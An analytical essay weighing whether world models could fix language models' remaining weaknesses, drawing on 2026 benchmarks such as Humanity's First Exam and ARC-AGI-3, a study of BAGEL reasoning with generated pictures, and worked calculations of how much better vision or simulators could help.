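World models could even out language models' abilities only if the remaining weaknesses come from lacking something a world model can supply. The well-known examples of the jagged frontier don't help much in judging this, because newer models fail in different ways. In late 2026 the best models still misjudge pictures and get an easy question right on one try and wrong on the next. Few of the mistakes recorded in the main tests clearly involve forces or movement.

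### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published on 24 November, tests models for such mistakes. It has 544 new questions that most people find easy, based on failures that users had posted on social media. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

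The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family begins with a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong in May or June, and the other three questions change its wording, objects or layout. The researchers then tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The stricter score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each, so a single mistake in 16 answers fails the family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

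Sixteen answers give a model many chances to slip. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

of the families. The real average is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in a few families. But these families aren't beyond the models either. Given four attempts, all five solved every one. They have the ability and don't apply it reliably.

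Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, which is below the best models, even though a family of questions stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four raters got its first question right. The models' mistakes look strange mainly because the same models can do research mathematics.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which is a reason to doubt that longer chains of reasoning will fix the remaining errors.

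### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, seems an even better case for world models. It consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, earlier versions measured passive reasoning, while this one requires an agent to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent has to discover what each action does, which amounts to learning a transition model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ from scratch.

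The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its notes and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's result with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) adds the result with a provider adapter, a separate setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December results, and NVIDIA (2026) reports how its agent system AVO performed with an older Claude model.

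| System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nvidia's AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, contest winner | Open-source, runs offline | 72.56% |

A model that goes from 30% to 100% without new training already had the basic ability to work out the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller change that makes the cause clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled the company. The score tripled after engineers let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses the older part of a long record. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol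 finished all six levels with the new settings.

Memory was therefore a large part of the problem. A player who works out what each button does can fairly be said to have built a world model, but GPT-5.6 Sol built its model in text while playing. This fits the view that language models can already learn how an environment works, at least when the environment is a small grid and they can remember what they tried.

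The standard run with GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, so a cheaper way to predict the result of a move would be useful even where reasoning and memory close a gap.

### Floor plans and moving objects

People no longer outperform AI models on every test of spatial reasoning. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, using about 20 interior photos of each and a notepad to record what it learns. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586, which is not especially good on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Kelly and colleagues used to pick their questions in the spring, ranks 23rd of the 34 models on the chart, so Google's models have improved quickly.

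Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an earlier relative of the model that supervises Google's robots, is third from last. It is older and probably smaller than the leaders, so the comparison is imperfect, but specialising in physical tasks evidently didn't make it good at floor plans.

The gap between people and models seems to have closed on text tests. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them involving space and time. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the site's claim that they beat every model is now crossed out.

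Basic vision is still a weakness of AI models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions chosen because people find them easy, ranging from reading text to tracking objects. The models it tests have consistent weaknesses on these tasks.

People also have a jagged frontier. *FlowBench* (2026) tested two people on questions about how a scene changes when something in it moves. They answered 84% of questions correctly when the movement didn't affect the answer, but only 68.5% when it did. On questions about what is in front of what, their accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. In every one of these mistakes, they failed to update the picture and gave the answer that would have been right before the movement.

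Leading models judged distances better than the two human participants did. Two participants are far too few for precise figures, and the people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, we can't assume that every normal adult has a good simulator and that AI systems only need to catch up.

### Five kinds of failure

These results suggest at least five causes, and a world model would help with some much more than others.

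| Cause | Example | What a world model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Miscounting mugs | Better visual features, if training on video produces them |
| Spatial and physical prediction | Following a path, or working out a view from another side | A generated picture of the result |
| Inconsistency across rewordings | Passing three versions of a question and failing the fourth | A single stored scene behind all four answers |
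| Memory and continual learning | Losing track of what a button did | Very little |
| Long plans | Keeping a household job going for an hour | A way to try out steps in advance |

The second row is the strongest case. A person asked whether a sofa will fit around a corner may picture it turning. A language model usually has to describe each position in words or coordinates, and can lose information each time. A world model could directly generate an image of the turned sofa for the language model to inspect.

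The case that world models would improve perception is less direct. A model doesn't need to predict anything to count mugs in a photograph, because the mugs are already in the picture. Learning to predict the next frame of a video might still teach a network to separate objects, since a mug moves as a unit, and this could make counting easier. LeCun's supporters can point to the V-JEPA encoders, which worked better for robot control than one trained to fill in pixels. But a developer can also improve perception by training on labelled pictures or letting the model zoom in, and neither method involves learning how a scene changes over time.

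A model could answer more consistently if it used the same record of the scene for all four versions of a question. This favors storing the world explicitly. A frame generator such as Genie wouldn't necessarily help, because it can produce a different picture each time it runs. A stored scene also wouldn't help with the exam's 52 questions on following constraints such as "answer without using the letter e", because they don't involve a physical scene.

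World models don't solve the memory problem either. Genie 4's scenes drift after about a minute, and learning to predict how a cup falls doesn't teach a system to remember last week's mistakes. Simulation could in principle help with long plans, but errors add up over a long rollout, and earlier agents made poor use of even a perfect simulator.

Hassabis similarly attributed poor spatial understanding to the lack of a world model, but letter-counting errors and careless logic to other causes.

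### How much could better vision fix?

The exam's figures allow a rough upper bound. The five best models failed about 14% of the families. If 73% of those failures were perceptual, and a world model removed every one of them, the share still failing would be

$$14\% \times (1 - 0.73) \approx 4\%.$$

The two figures measure different things. The 14% is a share of families, and a family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong. The 73% is a share of individual wrong answers, and may include those of weaker models, whose mistakes could have a different mix of causes.

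The mismatch matters a lot. In a hypothetical set of 100 families with 1,600 answers in total, a model gets 48 answers (3%) wrong. Of these mistakes, 35 are perceptual and 13 are not. The model fails 14 families, and no family contains both kinds of mistake.

| How the mistakes fall | Families with perceptual mistakes | Families with other mistakes | Still failing after vision is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
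| Perceptual mistakes bunch together | 4 | 10 | 10% |
| Other mistakes bunch together | 13 | 1 | 1% |

Both rows are consistent with a 14% failure rate and a 73% perceptual share. The real remainder could be well above or below 4%, and only a count of perceptual failures by family would show which.

It is safer to calculate from a common base. The top five models get about 3% of answers wrong on a single try. If 73% of those mistakes disappeared, about 0.8% of answers would still be wrong. This still assumes that the top five make the same mix of mistakes as the models used to calculate the 73% figure.

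Perfect vision is also much more than a world model is expected to provide. If a world model fixed every mistake about positions, directions and paths (the 31%) but did not fix miscounted objects or misread colours, the same crude method suggests the models would still fail about 10% of families. Even this is generous, because many questions about position concern a still picture in which nothing has to move. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category that covers gravity, object permanence and other basic physics, and another eight concern cause and effect.

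The exam can't give a failure rate for ordinary use either, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that a model had gotten wrong. The bound on what a world model could do applies to this one deliberately awkward set of questions.

### Paper folding, cubes and mazes

A more direct approach is to let a language model generate pictures while it reasons and see where this helps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, did this with BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images. They trained it on worked solutions to seven kinds of puzzle. Some solutions gave the reasoning without describing the scene at each step, others described the scene in words or symbols, and others included a generated picture after each step.

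| Task | What the model has to work out | Did pictures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | How many holes a punched sheet has once it is unfolded | Yes |
| Object manipulation | What a scene contains after a series of additions, removals and colour changes | Yes |
| Ball tracking | Which hole a bouncing ball will enter | Yes |
| Stacked cubes | What the stack looks like from an unseen side | Yes |
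| Photos of real rooms | Where objects and areas lie in relation to the camera | Yes, but not consistently for other relations |
| Maze | A route to the exit | No |
| Sokoban | Which way to push the boxes | No |

In the paper-folding task, the model unfolds the sheet one crease at a time. When a flap with a hole opens, a mirror-image hole appears on the other side of the crease. A model can track the holes in words, but the outline of a half-unfolded sheet is awkward to describe. BAGEL reached the same accuracy with pictures as with verbal descriptions, using less than a quarter as many training examples.

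The difference is clearest with the cubes. Wu and colleagues compared the intermediate views with the correct ones, ignoring colour. The views the model wrote in symbols were almost never right, even though about half of the questions needed only a mirror image of a view it already had. The generated pictures scored above 50%. Generating pictures still gave an advantage of about 10% in final answers on stacks larger than any in training.

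In a maze, by contrast, one or two pairs of coordinates describe the whole situation. Wu and colleagues checked whether BAGEL tracked these internally, much as Kenneth Li's team had done with Othello. They hid the coordinates in the written reasoning and trained small classifiers to recover them from the network's activations. After BAGEL had trained on mazes, the classifiers were right nearly every time. A picture added nothing because the network already represented the position.

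Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this pattern. Let $p(A)$ be the ideal probabilities for the answer and $p_\theta(A)$ the model's, and let the solution have $H$ steps before the answer. The distance between the two has an upper limit with two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p_\theta(A)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} \varepsilon_i^{\text{reasoning}} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \varepsilon_i^{\text{world}}$$

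The first sum covers errors in the reasoning steps, and the second covers errors in the scenes that the model describes or generates between them. If the model produces no scenes, the second sum is zero, but each reasoning step is harder because the model has to track the scene internally. Generating a picture makes the next step easier, but the picture may be wrong. The benefit also can't exceed the amount of information about the scene that the next step requires, which in a maze is very little.

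The comparison seems fair in one important respect, because image training hadn't weakened BAGEL's verbal reasoning. A model built on the same language model but unable to generate images did about as well as BAGEL at reasoning in words. Reinforcement learning improved every version, but the gap remained.

The experiments have two weak points. For object manipulation and ball tracking, the researchers left out the version with written scene descriptions because they considered exact coordinates and arithmetic too hard for a model without tools. But current agents have tools, and one line of code can compute a ball's bounce off a vertical wall by reversing the sign of its horizontal velocity and leaving its vertical velocity unchanged. An agent that could read the starting positions accurately might not need pictures. Also, training with pictures gave BAGEL a correct image for every step,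 so it may have learned faster partly because its examples contained more information.

### Does the benefit spread?

Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL on each type of puzzle before testing it on that type. Their results therefore show that pictures are a good way to solve some spatial problems, but they leave open whether learning to predict the world makes a model better at other things, which it would have to do to even out the frontier.

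There is little evidence for wider transfer. Robot policies improved when researchers added future prediction to their training, but the improvement was on robot tasks. Gan and colleagues noted that adding visual data to language models has had mixed results. SIMA 2 got worse at coding, mathematics and science after its game training, although a model trained on games and text together from the start might avoid that.

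A controlled experiment could test whether world models would even out the jagged frontier, though it would be expensive. A developer would train two copies of a language model on the same text and images with the same computing power, but give one the additional objective of predicting what happens next in a video after an action. The developer would then test both on a benchmark like Humanity's First Exam and compare the results by category. If the second copy improved on questions about paths and physics but not on text questions, that would suggest world models are useful mainly for spatial and physical problems. If it also became more consistent on non-spatial questions, Hassabis's larger hope would be much more plausible.

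### The argument from mathematics

The strongest reason to doubt that AI needs physical grounding is how much AI has achieved without it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored poorly on puzzle games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that in any network where no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since each edge borders two faces.

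A language model can work from a list of which points are connected, which contains everything that matters, even though the problem looks spatial because people usually draw such networks. Kelly and colleagues mention two further results from 2026. One is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof-checking language. The other is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. AI made this progress while video models were still getting simpler motion wrong.

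This disproves any claim that high-level reasoning requires a physical simulator, but it does less to weaken the case for world models as a complement to language models. Mathematical problems come with complete definitions, and a proof checker can reject a bad step, so a model can practise on its own and get reliable feedback. A photograph of a cluttered table comes with no complete definitions and no equivalent checker. Wu and colleagues similarly leave open whether generated diagrams would help with mathematics, because its symbols already describe most of what matters.

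Progress in mathematics also makes the frontier more jagged if vision doesn't keep up, because a model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs is more uneven than one that can't do either. The results show that developers can improve models' strongest abilities without world models, but they provide little evidence about how to improve the weakest ones.

Other gaps did close, though, which is harder for supporters of world models to answer. On SimpleBench and Blueprint-Bench, new general models caught up with people within months. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory and a better harness accounted for most of the improvement. The early scores on these tests therefore didn't show that language models need a simulator. Supporters can reply that Gemini also trains on images and video, so some of its spatial progress may come from the kind of data they recommend. Google hasn't published a comparison that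 would isolate the effect of that data.

### A simulator with its own weak spots

World models are themselves uneven. Video generators can produce convincing reflections but get the Moon's gravity wrong, and some latent planners fail when the background changes colour. A language model that relied on world models would inherit some of these faults.

How much this matters depends on how good the language model already is. Take a hard paper-folding puzzle that a model solves 40% of the time alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that it succeeds 95% of the time when it has a correct picture of the unfolded sheet, and 10% of the time when a wrong picture misleads it. If the generator is right with probability $q$, the picture helps when

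$$0.95\,q + 0.10\,(1 - q) > 0.40,$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 35%. A mediocre generator is good enough. Now take an easy question that the model gets right 97% of the time, and suppose that a correct picture raises this to 99% while a wrong one lowers it to 50%. The generator then has to be right about 96% of the time just to break even.

An unreliable simulator can help a lot where a model is bad, but it can do harm where the model is already nearly perfect. Humanity's First Exam measures occasional slips on easy tasks, so the generated cube views that scored a little over 50% would be no use there. The model could avoid the harm by consulting the simulator only when its confidence was low, but agents in earlier experiments were poor at deciding when to simulate.

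Supporters of the complement view have a good reply to all of these calculations: the exam measures the wrong part of the frontier. A model takes it by typing an answer to a single question. The largest differences between people and machines are in jobs the exam leaves out, such as carrying a full cup, loading a dishwasher or noticing that a towel has slipped off the counter. Figure's robot failed 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes, at tidying and folding that most adults could finish without trouble, which is a much larger gap than the 3% of easy questions that the best models get wrong.

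The reply is convincing for robots, where learning to predict what happens next has already improved results. It also narrows the claim. A better simulator might help a system fold towels, but the system could still miscount mugs, ignore an instruction about wording or forget what it tried ten minutes ago.
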